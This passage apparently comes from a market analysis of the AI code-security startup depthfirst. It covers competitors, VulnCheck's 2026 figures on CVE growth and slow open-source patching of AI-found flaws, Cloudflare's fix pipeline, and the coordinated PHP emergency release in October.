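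Both companies look for flaws in their customers' own software, so they compete with depthfirst fairly directly. Three others that raised money do different security work. Horizon3 attacks its customers' live networks, often getting in through a weak password or a badly configured server. HiddenLayer protects AI models from tampering and misuse, and Upwind watches programs as they run in the cloud. A better code-reading model from an AI lab would threaten these three much less than it would threaten depthfirst, so their fundraising is weak evidence about depthfirst's prospects.

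Aikido's round suggests that depthfirst could face pressure from both the AI labs and other specialists. The labs have better models, and at least one specialist has far more money for sales. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, more than eight times depthfirst's total funding. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, but a security team that has them will want a good reason to pay for another scanner.

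### From finding flaws to fixing them

By early November, the CVE catalogue had gained 93,450 entries in 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That was almost twice the total for 2025 and far above the 66,000 forecast for the whole year. Anthropic's finds made up about 0.5% of the entries, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of those finds.

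VulnCheck also tracked Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the record grew by 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. Anthropic counts 629 patches, perhaps because it includes fixes not yet marked in the public record. VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure", which is too harsh on the maintainers at least, since Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. Its figures for curl are more worrying. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

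Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Businesses can assign a flaw to a paid engineer who knows the code, which volunteer projects often can't do. This helps depthfirst, because its paying customers are businesses and its platform already writes fixes.

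Cloudflare says that "raw candidate findings are cheap now". Its automatic fixer is the slowest part of its system, and a person must approve every change. In a typical repository, about ten of 80 confirmed flaws are urgent, and their fixes reach production within five days. Cloudflare releases the other fixes over 15 to 20 days so that a bad patch doesn't break the service, and a better bug-finding model would not shorten that wait.

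Some investors are backing companies that work only on this later stage. Hackuity, a French company that also raised money in 2026, collects reports from a customer's scanners, merges the duplicates and ranks what remains by risk. It gains from every new scanner a customer buys, whether depthfirst or a lab makes it. depthfirst can do some of this sorting for its own findings, but a large company with five scanners may prefer a neutral product that handles them all.

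An October case involving PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, showed how much work can follow the discovery of a flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, Cloudflare and others then spent about two months secretly preparing fixes and temporary protections.

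The emergency release came on 21 October. Word had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Every site that used PHP had to install the update before attackers reached it. Within five days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but nobody had yet seen mass attacks on real servers.
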